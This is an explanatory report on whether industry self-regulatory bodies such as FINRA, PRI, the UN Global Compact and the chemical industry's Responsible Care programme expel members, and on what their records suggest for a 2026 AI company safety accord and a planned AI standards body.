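# Do self-regulatory industry bodies expel members, and what does their record predict for AI safety pledges?

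## What self-regulatory bodies are and how they punish members

In industry self-regulation, firms write a code of rules for their own industry, and an organisation that they run or fund judges whether they follow it. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, such an organisation sets standards, monitors firms, and enforces the standards, typically through an independent third party. Chemical manufacturers, stockbrokers, timber companies, advertisers and investors all have self-regulatory bodies, most of them voluntary.

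A code that nobody enforces gives outsiders little reason to trust the firms that signed it. The penalty people usually have in mind is expulsion, which means ending a firm's membership against its will because it broke the code. How often, if ever, do industry bodies expel their members?

In September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed an AI safety accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). When Duball reported on the accord in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also planning a standards body. It would be modelled on the US brokers' regulator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic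 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Five kinds of body

A trade association is a voluntary group of competitors, and a few associations make following a code a condition of membership. *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash's early-2000s survey of American environmental codes, found that only about seven of the country's thousands of national associations had written an environmental code, and not all seven required members to adopt it. The board of the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, voted in 1989 to make its code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

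Certification schemes let a firm that passes an audit put their mark on its products or advertise its certificate, and they withdraw that right if the firm falls short. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose mark appears on timber and paper, also has rules for a certified company's whole corporate group. Its *Policy for Association* bars the group, including the parts that hold no certificate, from six activities, among them illegal logging and violations of workers' rights.

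A complaints body judges particular acts, usually after someone objects. The main one in American advertising is the National Advertising Division (NAD). The National Law Review describes its case against Larose Industries, which sold pencils as "Proudly Made in USA" although, according to the challenger, the components came from China. NAD can hear a case against an advertiser that hasn't joined anything, so there may be no membership to take away.

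Public lists of signatories have looser requirements. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) is a list of investors who promise to consider environmental, social and governance matters when they invest. The UN Global Compact is a similar list for companies in general, with ten principles. Such lists are easy to join by design. PRI, for example, says it keeps its minimum requirements out of the sign-up process to avoid discouraging investors who are just starting.

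The last type is the statutory self-regulator, which firms are legally required to join and whose penalties a government agency reviews. FINRA, for example, supervises American broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for clients and for themselves. It had 3,184 member firms in 2025, down from 3,249 the year before (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

Real organisations can fit more than one of these types. FSC, for instance, has both members and certificate holders, and a company can be one without being the other.

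### Who controls each step

Self-regulatory bodies enforce their rules through much the same steps, but they differ in who carries out each one. Someone detects a breach, someone decides how serious it is, someone imposes a penalty, and the firm complies, appeals or leaves.

| Kind of body | Who detects | Who decides | What the firm can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association (American Chemistry Council, about 2000) | The member itself, with an optional outside review | The association's board and staff | Improve or resign |
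| Certification scheme (FSC) | Anyone with evidence, then investigators whom FSC appoints | A panel of experts; the board, if the panel recommends cutting ties | Complete a remedy plan and apply to return |
| Complaints body (NAD) | A challenger, such as a competitor | NAD | Comply, appeal, or refuse and face referral to a federal agency |
| Signatory list (PRI) | The signatory itself, in its annual report | The PRI board, by majority vote | Comply, appeal to a board committee, or leave |
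| Statutory self-regulator (FINRA) | FINRA's examiners, investors who complain | FINRA and its appeal panel | Comply, or appeal to a government agency |

The voluntary bodies look weakest at detecting violations. PRI has three minimum requirements: a responsible-investment policy covering more than half of the signatory's assets, staff responsible for it, and senior oversight. PRI relies on the signatory's own answers to judge whether it meets them, so an investor that wrote a policy and then ignored it would have a fair chance of passing. PRI concedes that the data is self-reported but argues that publishing the answers encourages accuracy, which may well be true of investors whose clients read them. FSC takes allegations from anyone, as well as from press reports and court cases, so a company cannot prevent scrutiny of a matter by leaving it out of a form. FINRA received 11,908 complaints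 directly from investors in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*, in addition to what its own examinations found.

The decision can take a long time. PRI puts a signatory that fails its requirements on a confidential "engagement list" for two years, during which staff try at least six times to reach it and help it comply. The board votes only after that. FSC first encourages the complainant and the company to talk. If that fails, it weighs the evidence and, if necessary, appoints investigators that both sides have approved. A panel may then keep the company, keep it on conditions with deadlines, or recommend ending the relationship, in which case the board makes the final decision.

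The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, can overturn FINRA's decisions. In August 2025 Wilson-Davis & Co., a Salt Lake City firm facing a $490,000 fine, took its case from FINRA's appeal panel to the SEC, according to FINRA's monthly list of disciplinary actions (FINRA, 2025). The SEC also backs FINRA when a penalty is upheld.

What happens after a penalty depends mostly on how easily the firm can leave. PRI's *Signatory Accountability Rules* let a signatory leave at any stage of the process, and PRI will not then name it as having failed the requirements. An investor that expects to be delisted therefore has good reason to leave first. NAD cannot compel anyone either, but it has legal backing, meaning a government power that takes over when a body's own penalty fails or the firm refuses to cooperate. BBB National Programs, which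 runs NAD, says it refers advertisers to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, if they decline to take part or to comply with a decision. NAD did this when Larose refused to take part, and said it would also notify the online platforms with which it has a reporting relationship. Brokers find it much harder to leave, since a firm that leaves FINRA generally has to give up dealing with the public.

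### From a private warning to expulsion

Most penalties are much milder than expulsion, and many never become public. The mildest is a private letter or a call from a board member. Next, the body may name the laggard to other members but not to the public. It can then set formal conditions with a deadline, publish a finding, impose a fine, suspend the member and, at or near the end of the scale, expel it. Starting with mild penalties and escalating only if the breach continues is called graduated sanctions. To collect fines, a body needs some hold over the firm. FINRA, which has legal backing, collects far more in fines than voluntary bodies do. In 2024 it ordered $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, and another $24 million in repayments to customers.

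Nash reproduces a scale of sanctions by the management scholar Michael Lenox, which rises in severity from introspection through peer pressure, disclosure to peers and expulsion up to public disclosure and mandatory fines. Ranking expulsion below public disclosure makes sense because an association can expel a member quietly. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members resell chemicals for the manufacturers, ended the membership of nine companies that refused an on-site audit but would not name them. Customers who never learn of an expulsion cannot hold it against the supplier.

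Several other events can be mistaken for expulsion in a table of figures. Suspension removes a firm's rights for a fixed time or until it corrects a fault. It is not always a punishment. BSI, a British company that certifies management systems, may suspend a certificate because the client failed badly, refused to let auditors in, or asked for the suspension. According to a drafting comment left in BSI's text, the public directory shows only active certificates, so a suspended one disappears from the search results.

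Delisting removes a firm from a public list, usually because it did not report or pay. Loss of a certificate ends the right to use a label, and it may affect only one site or product line while the company remains a member. Disassociation, FSC's term for a much broader penalty, ends the trademark licences, withdraws every certificate in the corporate group and blocks the group from returning until it has completed a remedy plan. If the group later buys a certified company, that company loses its certificate too, whatever its own conduct. One disassociation can therefore be counted as a single decision or as many lost certificates.

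Expulsion figures don't count firms that quit after the body tells them to comply, because those departures are recorded as voluntary. According to Nash, the American Chemistry Council said it had never expelled a member, although some firms had reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

### How to read an expulsion count

A usable record of expulsions includes the number of expulsions, the total number of members, the period covered, and the reason for each expulsion. The reason is most often missing, and it matters most because unpaid dues and late paperwork are far easier to prove than misconduct.

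The UN Global Compact's expulsion count is misleading without the reason for the expulsions. UN Global Compact (2015) announced that it had expelled 657 companies in 2014. Of these, 372 were expelled in the second half of the year, or 10 percent of the 3,760 participants due to report in those months. The companies were expelled for failing to file a progress report two years in a row, not for breaking the Compact's ten principles. The Compact conceded in a press release carried by CSRwire that a company with no report may still be following the principles, and its *Integrity Measures Note* states that it does not aim to be a compliance-based initiative.

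The UN Global Compact's running total of delisted participants is even harder to use, because it combines expulsions with voluntary departures. Its *Delisted Participants* page gives a figure of 19,165, with columns for sector, type, country and date but none for the reason. The total includes charities and other non-business participants, and even "Global Compact Network Singapore", which, judging by its name, is a branch of the Compact itself. According to the Compact's *Non-business application handbook*, every participant that leaves gets the status "delisted", whether for what the handbook calls integrity reasons, which include missing reports, or for administrative reasons, which usually means that the participant asked to leave.

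FINRA's figures are much better, though they have limits. It expelled 19 firms and suspended 16 from 2020 to 2024. In 2024 it expelled four of its 3,249 member firms, or roughly one in 800. The annual table does not give reasons, so a reader has to look them up in the individual cases, which FINRA publishes in a searchable database. FINRA also barred 182 individuals from the industry in 2024, and counting them as expelled firms would make the expulsion rate more than forty times too high. FINRA warns that its formal actions leave out the many investigations it settled informally or closed without action.

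The expulsion rate depends as much on the denominator as on the number of expulsions. PRI delisted seven signatories for failing its minimum requirements between 2018 and September 2024, or about one in 400 of the more than 3,000 investors on its list. A fairer base is the 389 signatories that PRI had found to be falling short, of which it delisted just under 2 percent. PRI reports that 87 percent of the 389 went on to comply. That leaves about 50 that did not, or had not yet, and the seven delisted are about 14 percent of those. PRI would presumably read the 87 percent as proof that patient engagement works. It may be, although complying meant having a policy and people to oversee it, and the figure doesn't measure how signatories invested.

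Most of the other 40-odd either left voluntarily or were still in the process. According to an earlier PRI notice, 23 of the 165 signatories it flagged in 2018 had since left voluntarily or been removed for not filing a report. PRI did not count any of these departures as a failure to meet the requirements. The board formally delisted five in 2020.

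## When the threat of expulsion deters, and when a body will use it

A firm that breaks its industry's code usually saves money by doing so. To deter it, the self-regulatory body has to make the expected loss from punishment at least as large as the saving. Call the saving c, the chance that the body detects the breach p, the chance that it punishes a breach it has detected q, and the firm's loss from punishment S. The breach does not pay when

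p × q × S ≥ c

Suppose a breach saves a firm $200,000, the body detects half of all breaches, and expulsion would cost the firm $500,000. To cancel the firm's expected gain, the body has to expel at least 80 percent of the offenders it catches, because 0.5 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $200,000. If it expels only one in ten, the expected loss is $25,000, and the firm comes out $175,000 ahead on average. One in ten is not unrealistically low, given that PRI had delisted only about one in seven of its signatories that had yet to comply.

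Because the terms multiply, a body cannot always make up for weakness at one step by being tough at another. If the body in the example detected fewer than 40 percent of breaches, it would fail to deter them even if it expelled every member it caught. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 such programmes, similarly argues that firms can shirk under strong standards where monitoring and enforcement are weak.

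The formula describes a firm that decides only by calculating average outcomes. But some managers follow a code because they agree with it, and others overestimate the risk of getting caught. The formula is still a useful test of a threat, since a code that works only on firms that already agree with it doesn't need a penalty.

### Why a voluntary body cannot raise the penalty at will

If p or q is low, the obvious answer is a larger S. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) gives two examples of self-governing groups with harsh penalties. New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished, and at the medieval Champagne fairs a judiciary chosen by the traders expelled those who broke their bargains. A modern trade association can't destroy a member's property. Antitrust law, which restricts competitors from acting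 together against a rival, rules out collective boycotts and makes fines legally risky. Expulsion is therefore the heaviest penalty most associations have.

An expelled firm loses the value of its membership, M, and suffers the harm of public disgrace, D. M is often smaller than it looks, because it includes only benefits that non-members can't get. As Nash points out, a firm can enjoy many benefits of an association, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, analyse voluntary environmental programmes as clubs, in the economist's sense of a group that can keep non-members from using what it provides. The main thing such a programme can withhold is its brand, the right to tell customers, investors and regulators that the firm belongs. A sawmill whose buyers insist on a label therefore has much more to lose than a manufacturer whose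 customers have never heard of its trade association.

A firm can also resign. If compliance costs it more than M and D together, no threat of expulsion will make it comply, and if it resigns before the body rules on its case, it may escape most of the disgrace. Suppose the $500,000 in the example consists of $300,000 in lost membership benefits and $200,000 in disgrace. A firm that can resign quietly after detection risks only the $300,000. Even if the body pursued every offender it caught, the expected loss would be 0.5 × $300,000, or $150,000, and the breach would be profitable. If the firm had been unable to resign first, the same threat would have deterred it at q = 0.8.

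A body could close much of this gap by announcing that a firm left while under investigation. PRI's promise not to discuss signatories that leave probably makes investors more willing to sign up, but it also removes D from the penalty.

### Free riders and firms with something to hide

Firms accept a code because they share a reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* collects stock market evidence that one company's error costs its rivals money. When a drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rival drug stocks fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After someone poisoned Tylenol capsules, makers of over-the-counter medicines lost an estimated $4.06 billion in market value. Barnett and King treat the shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that one boat can damage for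 all the others.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that members of a large group tend not to contribute to a shared good, because each benefits whether or not it contributes. This free riding can happen outside a programme or inside it. A chemical company that never signs the code still gains if the public comes to trust chemical companies. A company that signs and then does nothing gains more, because it can also advertise its membership.

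Olson allowed for exceptions in small groups and groups with a few very large members, where somebody may value the shared good enough to pay for it alone. King and Lenox suggest in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that DuPont was in this position, because its own reputation made up so much of the chemical industry's that joining made sense even if others shirked.

Free riding inside a programme gets worse when the programme attracts firms with poor records. King and Lenox describe a code without penalties as a potential "smoke screen". A common code makes companies look alike, when outsiders could otherwise learn something from their different responses to public pressure. It also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can argue that it followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent. Both benefits are worth most to a firm with a poor record, so a lax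 programme is prone to adverse selection. It also risks moral hazard, because a member that joined in good faith has less reason to keep spending on safety once it is insured.

Lenox concludes that the most workable remedy is to monitor members and expel those that don't comply. A credible threat of expulsion would also keep some bad firms from applying. He cites a comparison he and Nash made of four trade programmes, in which those that avoided adverse selection had a history of expulsions. Four programmes are a small sample, and they differed in more than their willingness to expel.

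Other scholars think this puts too much weight on formal penalties, but King and Lenox's emissions data from the chemical industry gave their view little support. As King and Lenox describe that view, a chief executive whose firm comes last in a closed-door ranking will be embarrassed enough to improve, members will gradually absorb the code's values, and laggards will copy methods that save them money.

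The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users governed themselves, some for centuries. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she reports that some users monitor one another and punish rule-breakers even at a loss to themselves, which a theory of short-term self-interest would not predict. They follow burdensome rules as long as they believe most others do too. Graduated sanctions are one of the design principles she drew from the systems that lasted. A small penalty for a first offence reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that somebody is watching.

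The formula gives another reason to start with a mild penalty. A body may hesitate for years over an expulsion but issue a reprimand within weeks. If a public reprimand would cost the firm in the example $100,000, and the body used it in nine cases out of ten, the expected loss would be $45,000, compared with $25,000 for an expulsion used in one case out of ten. Both are far below the $200,000 saving, so the reprimand has to lead to heavier penalties. The body will also find it much easier to expel a firm that has ignored two warnings than one it has never warned.

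Ostrom's cases may make industry self-regulation look more effective than it is, however. Villagers who share a forest meet constantly and would find it hard to move away, whereas a company can resign from an association by sending a letter.

### What expulsion costs the body

A body that expels a member protects the reputation of the remaining members and shows them that it will enforce its rules. But it loses the member's dues, and some of its claim to speak for the industry. It loses goodwill too, because the board members who vote may do business with the firm or expect to face a similar vote themselves. It could also be sued. Lenox notes that some antitrust experts suspect leading firms of using self-regulation to force out cheaper rivals, and an expelled firm's lawyers would probably make that argument.

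The benefits of an expulsion spread across all the members, while the staff and board bear most of the unpleasantness. Enforcement is therefore itself a shared good, and each member would rather someone else did it.

How much a body loses by expelling a member depends on how many members it has. An association of 180 equal firms, about the number King and Lenox counted in the American chemical association, would lose about half a percent of its dues and coverage. A body of three, like the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, would lose a third. The two remaining firms would then be running an industry code that a major competitor no longer followed. If the public judged the three companies together, those two would also still suffer for what the third did.

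A large association can face the same problem, because it usually depends on some members more than others. Lenox thinks that Responsible Care would probably have collapsed if leading firms such as Dow and DuPont had left. An association in that position can expel a small solvents company without risking its own survival, but not the firms whose accidents would do the most damage.

Small groups do have the advantage that their members have far more reason to watch one another and complain. When the group's reputation suffers, each firm in a group of three bears roughly a third of the harm, compared with about half a percent in a group of 190. A small body might therefore enforce its code seriously without ever expelling anyone, if it had a lesser penalty that its members cared about.

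The need to recruit members also discourages enforcement. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a tension in all clubs between attracting members and upholding standards. Potoski and Prakash explain why this tension has no general solution. A brand becomes better known as more firms carry it, which favors leniency, but a brand that every firm carries does little to distinguish the good ones. The pressure to be lenient will be strongest when a body is new, with few members and an unknown name, which is also when its decisions teach members what to expect.

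### How a threat from government changes the body's choice

So far the body has answered only to its members. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a mathematical model of what happens when a government can step in. In the model, a customer gives an agent, such as a broker, money to invest. Only the agent sees whether the investment does well, so the agent can report a bad result after a good one and keep the difference. The agents' self-regulatory body discourages this by investigating a share of the bad results and punishing liars. Customers also discourage it by paying agents a bonus for reporting good results.

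The result rests on these assumptions, which van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, sets out in full:

- The body maximises the total welfare of the agents, and the government maximises that of the customers.
- Agents dislike risk, start with no wealth and cannot lose more than they have, which caps the penalty. Customers are neutral about risk and differ in what they could earn elsewhere.
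- There are at least as many agents as customers. Each customer makes an agent a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and customers bear the cost of investigations.
- An investigation costs the government more than it costs the body, and the government doesn't repeat the body's investigations.
- Acting alone, the government would investigate more often than the body would acting alone.
- The body moves first. The government sees how often the body investigates and then decides how many investigations to add.

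When no government can step in, the body investigates less often than customers would like. Rare investigations make lying more tempting, so customers have to pay the body's members larger bonuses to keep them honest. Once the government can step in, the body raises its enforcement "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement". It investigates at exactly the rate the government would have chosen if acting alone, and the government then investigates nobody.

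Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a laboratory game. In their baseline version, a good investment returns 200 and a bad one 20, so an agent gains 180 by lying. If the body never investigates, the bonus has to equal that gain. Under their assumptions about risk, the bonus falls to about 83 if the body investigates 32 percent of bad results and to about 20 if it investigates 67 percent. The table gives the payoffs, in points, for the three investigation rates the body can choose.

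| Share the body investigates | No government: members / customers | Government's best reply | With government: members / customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 1 | Investigate 67% | 8 / 6 |
| 32% | 17 / 7 | Investigate a further 32% | 10 / 9 |
| 67% | 11 / 13 | Investigate none | 11 / 13 |

Without government oversight, the body picks 32 percent, which earns its members 17 points. With oversight, the same choice triggers expensive official investigations and leaves the members with 10. They do better if the body picks 67 percent, which earns them 11 and raises the customers' payoff from 7 to 13. Van Koten and Ortmann found that people playing the two roles for money behaved broadly in line with the model.

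In van Koten's model, the good result disappears if the body can announce strict enforcement and then not carry it out, with the government finding out only afterwards. The body investigates nobody, the government does all the work at higher cost, and in the baseline game members end up with 8 points and customers with 6. In van Koten's experiments with 216 participants, fewer than half of the pairs typically played this way in the first three rounds, but 75 to 85 percent did by the last few. As a fairly light remedy, van Koten proposes that the government check that the body does what it announced, without taking over its investigations.

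Two features of the model limit what it can predict for voluntary bodies. Agents cannot resign from the body, so the model fits a statutory self-regulator much better than a trade association. The body also becomes only as strict as the government would have been. If officials cannot or will not act, the threat of government action does not make the body stricter.

Customers can also apply pressure. In an earlier version of the model, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), DeMarzo and colleagues found that the body enforces more vigorously when customers have better alternatives to its members. But in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty show that a body's investigations can replace the penalties customers would otherwise impose by taking their business away, and leave customers worse off.

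### Three ways to arrive at zero expulsions

In the 2005 model, bonuses and investigations together keep every agent honest, so nobody is ever punished, whether the body is strict or lax. Observers can identify a lax body by its members' high bonuses. Real industries are messier, but a lack of punishment is also ambiguous there. If a body has never expelled anyone, its members may all comply, it may not enforce its code, or offenders may leave before it judges them. Other observations can help distinguish these cases.

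| Explanation for zero expulsions | Outside evidence of breaches | Resignations | Lesser penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members comply | Little, even where outsiders look hard | Few, and unrelated to warnings | Some, followed by correction |
| The body does not enforce | Plenty, involving current members | Few, since nobody has reason to go | Few or none |
| Offenders leave first | Breaches by firms that have since left | Clustered after warnings or audits | Warnings and deadlines, then departures |

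Outside evidence is the most valuable of the three, because a body that rarely detects breaches will have few on record whether or not its members comply. It can come from court cases, journalists or government data. For example, the US Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of factories' toxic emissions, which researchers can use without a trade association's cooperation.

Even good data cannot prove a breach if the code is vague. King and Lenox note that Responsible Care required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could in principle have complied by using less office paper. Under a code like that, a body can truthfully report that it has found no violations.

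The explanations can also be true at the same time. A body may ignore its largest members' breaches while pushing small offenders to resign, and a total for the whole membership would not show the difference.

The smaller a body is, the less can be inferred from a record of no expulsions. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5 percent of members commit a serious breach each year, and that the body detects half of these and expels one in ten of the offenders it catches. An association of 190 members would then have less than a 1 percent chance of going ten years without an expulsion, so a decade without one would be strong evidence that at least one of those figures was too high. A body of three members would have a 93 percent chance. Even if it expelled 80 percent of the offenders it caught, enough to deter in the earlier example, it would still have about a 55 percent chance of going a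 decade without an expulsion.

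## Chemicals: peer pressure and resignations instead of expulsion

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt chemical companies that had no connection with the plant. King and Lenox cite polls showing that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a survey that Dow's Canadian subsidiary conducted around its plants in the early 1980s. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those farther away judged Dow by their opinion of the industry.

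Canada's chemical association wrote a one-page statement of principles in 1979, but several members balked at signing it because their lawyers worried that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984 the association made the commitment a condition of membership, and it later added six detailed codes. The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme and its name, Responsible Care, at the end of the 1980s. The American version had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, ranging from emergency planning to the supervision of customers.

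The American association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company whose operations were persistently inconsistent with Responsible Care.

### Who knew that a member was behind

Every member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first, members had no deadline for putting the codes into practice. According to Nash, the association hired a consultant to add up the scores, and only that consultant knew how any one member was doing. The board could expel a company, but the scores it received did not show which companies were behind.

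The association's leaders knew that this arrangement had a credibility problem. Members had agreed to improve every year, each at its own pace, and in March 1992 the leaders discussed how to measure progress convincingly without changing those terms. The minutes, in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Executive Committee Meeting* (1992), list "discomfort with third party audits" among the points raised. At the same meeting, the committee approved a proposed budget of $34.3 million for the coming year, including $10 million to publicise Responsible Care.

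Over the next 15 years the association gradually let more people see how each member was doing.

| Year | What the association introduced | Who saw an individual member's results |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Annual self-assessment | A consultant |
| 1994 | Optional review by a visiting team | The member, which could keep the report to itself |
| 1996 | A deadline of December 1999 for adopting every practice | A committee of the board, which received the names of laggards |
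| 2000 | A ranking of all 191 members on parts of the code | The other members |
| 2002 to 2007 | Compulsory audits, and performance data on a public website | Anyone, in the case of the performance data |

Once the board committee had the laggards' names, board members and staff contacted those companies and urged them to do more. King and Lenox quote a board member who called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

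The optional review was less demanding than an audit. A consultant put together a team of chemical managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, to interview staff and walk around the plant. The team checked, for example, that the company had a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000. Ford was not impressed by the reviews and wanted an independent auditor to do the checking. It and General Motors had told their main suppliers in 1999 to get certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

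By 2002 the programme no longer required much more than the law did. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules then covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. The association announced an overhaul in 2002. According to Quality Digest, the new programme required certification by outside auditors at headquarters and at individual plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

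### Resignations, and one request to leave

The association's record of no expulsions is well supported up to about 2000. In 2013, Vidovic and colleagues still cited a work from 2000 for the claim that the association had never expelled a member. The later research on Responsible Care discussed below measures emissions, accidents and inspections, not expulsions.

The resignations under pressure are harder to assess because Nash doesn't name the companies or say how many there were. Most of them probably resigned after 1996, when the board first learned who the laggards were. King and Lenox looked at companies that left between 1991 and 1996 and found little difference between them and those that stayed. If the association had been pushing out its worst polluters in those years, the companies that left should have been dirtier than the rest.

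The Canadian association had about 70 members. According to Brian Wastle, its vice-president for Responsible Care in 1998, only two members had ever left over the programme. One disagreed with the programme's advertising. The association asked the other to leave because it was not carrying out the required public outreach. This was effectively an expulsion, but a count of expulsions would not include it because the company left when asked.

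Neither company left over pollution, although the association had at least one member with a serious offence. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental law. The association's policy was to treat a violation as a "red flag" and judge each case on its merits, rather than withdraw certification automatically. Moffet and colleagues report that officials thought keeping a violator could discredit the programme, but expelling one would end the other members' influence over a company whose behaviour would still affect the industry's reputation. Dow's survey supports the point about reputation, since people who cannot tell Dow from its competitors are unlikely to know which companies belong to the association.

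The Canadian association relied instead on embarrassment. Chief executives met every quarter in six regional groups to compare their progress, and Wastle said that admitting failure in front of peers was so severe a consequence that only one member had ever withdrawn without meeting even the minimum standards. From 1994, teams that included a local resident and a member of the association's advisory panel also checked each company's management systems. Members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues attribute only part of that drop to Responsible Care, because the government had also made emissions reporting compulsory and set legal limits on some substances.

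### The request to expel three makers of flame retardants

In May 2012 the Chicago Tribune published a four-part investigation of the companies that make flame retardants for furniture and other goods. Twenty-one state legislators from ten states wrote on 4 June to Cal Dooley, the head of the American Chemistry Council, as the association was by then called. They asked him to expel Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the world's main producers of brominated flame retardants, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* (2012). A coalition of campaign groups made the same request in a separate letter, which Toxic-Free Future published as *Chemical Industry Challenged to Repudiate Unethical Members*.

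The accusations concerned lobbying. Painting & Coating Industry's *State Legislators Speak Out on Chemical Industry Tactics* (2012) summarises the tactics the Tribune described. They included misrepresenting the science on whether the chemicals worked and were safe, and creating a group called Citizens for Fire Safety to counter opposition from firefighters and health organisations. The industry also employed an expert witness who repeatedly told a questionable story about a child dying in a fire.

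The association replied the next day, 5 June, defending its members. It wrote that the three companies had "great confidence in their chemistries", would release their existing safety research and would do more testing where warranted. It also called for reform of the federal law on toxic chemicals, and said that Responsible Care "is primarily an industry performance measurement and reporting initiative". Neither account of the exchange mentions disciplinary action.

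The association's description of Responsible Care is narrower than the programme's principles, at least as King and Lenox reproduce them from a 1991 document. Under the fourth principle, members commit to report promptly to officials and the public on the health hazards of chemicals. Under the ninth, they commit to work with governments on responsible laws. A company that misled legislators about the risks of its product would arguably have broken both. But the association itself lobbied for the industry, so it was unlikely to judge its members' lobbying.

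Its own advisers had complained about this for years. Ernest Partridge, a philosopher who joined the association's Public Advisory Panel in 1994, recalls in *Corporate Self-Regulation* that lobbying was the panel's primary concern every year. In December 2000, the association told panel members that it was closing the panel. Partridge suspects that the election of a friendlier president had made the panel less useful as proof of good behaviour, though he admits this is speculation.

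Under criticism from federal and state lawmakers, all three companies said they were reviewing their advocacy, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Chemical Firms Reviewing Flame Retardant Advocacy Efforts*, but at that point they had shown no public sign of cutting ties with Citizens for Fire Safety.

### Why the distributors' association was stricter

The National Association of Chemical Distributors began its own code in 1991. The first deadline, for submitting a self-assessment, was 1 July 1992, and the board suspended several companies that missed it. All of them later complied and rejoined. In October 1994 the association began requiring members to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and in 1995 it terminated the membership of three companies that refused. The nine terminations over on-site audits followed a vote in May 1998 to make those audits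 compulsory.

All 12 terminations were therefore for refusing verification. A refusal is easy to prove, and a board can act on it without judging how dangerous a warehouse is. Members that let the auditors in faced much less risk of termination. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 checks and found only three companies that needed a second one. A company with deficiencies had a year to correct them.

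The distributors were strict because of pressure from the manufacturers that supplied them. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit their distributors' safety practices, and the manufacturers' contracts gave them free access to distributors' sites. A distributor with ten suppliers could face ten audits, each with its own checklist. Many distributors wanted one audit that every supplier would accept, but suppliers had little reason to accept it if the association let members opt out. A distributor that lost its membership would therefore lose a practical benefit, whereas lobbying helps members and non-members alike.

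Seven manufacturers, including Dow and Shell, negotiated a further inspection for distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. The standard audit might confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks, whereas the new inspection described how its staff actually unloaded them. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for these inspections and could read the report before signing or renewing a contract. Distributors had most reason to fear losing a supplier, which could happen without a vote by their competitors.

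This may also explain why the association could keep the terminated companies' names secret without making the threat of termination worthless. A manufacturer could presumably ask a distributor for proof of verification, but people living near the warehouse had no similar way to press the distributor.

Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they trade with. She leaves open whether the distributors' stricter programme made chemical handling safer, because nobody had yet studied its results.

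### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care changed conduct without expulsions. They used the emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit, measured how far each plant was above or below that level, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

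Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly, by about 6 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how much companies differ) per year. In a second comparison, between the periods before and after 1990, the average yearly reduction in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members. Among members it rose by about 2 points, which was too little to count as a change.

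When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members might also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more honestly. The data end in 1996, the year the board first saw the laggards' names, so they provide little evidence about the firmer peer pressure that followed. King and Lenox were more confident that membership had not made companies improve faster.

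Companies choose whether to join, which makes any such comparison difficult. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to deal with this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Part of their solution was to look at a company's other plants. If Dow joined Responsible Care because of local pressure in New Jersey, for example, its Louisiana plant would also become a member's plant, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar plants outside the programme comes closer to isolating the effect of membership.

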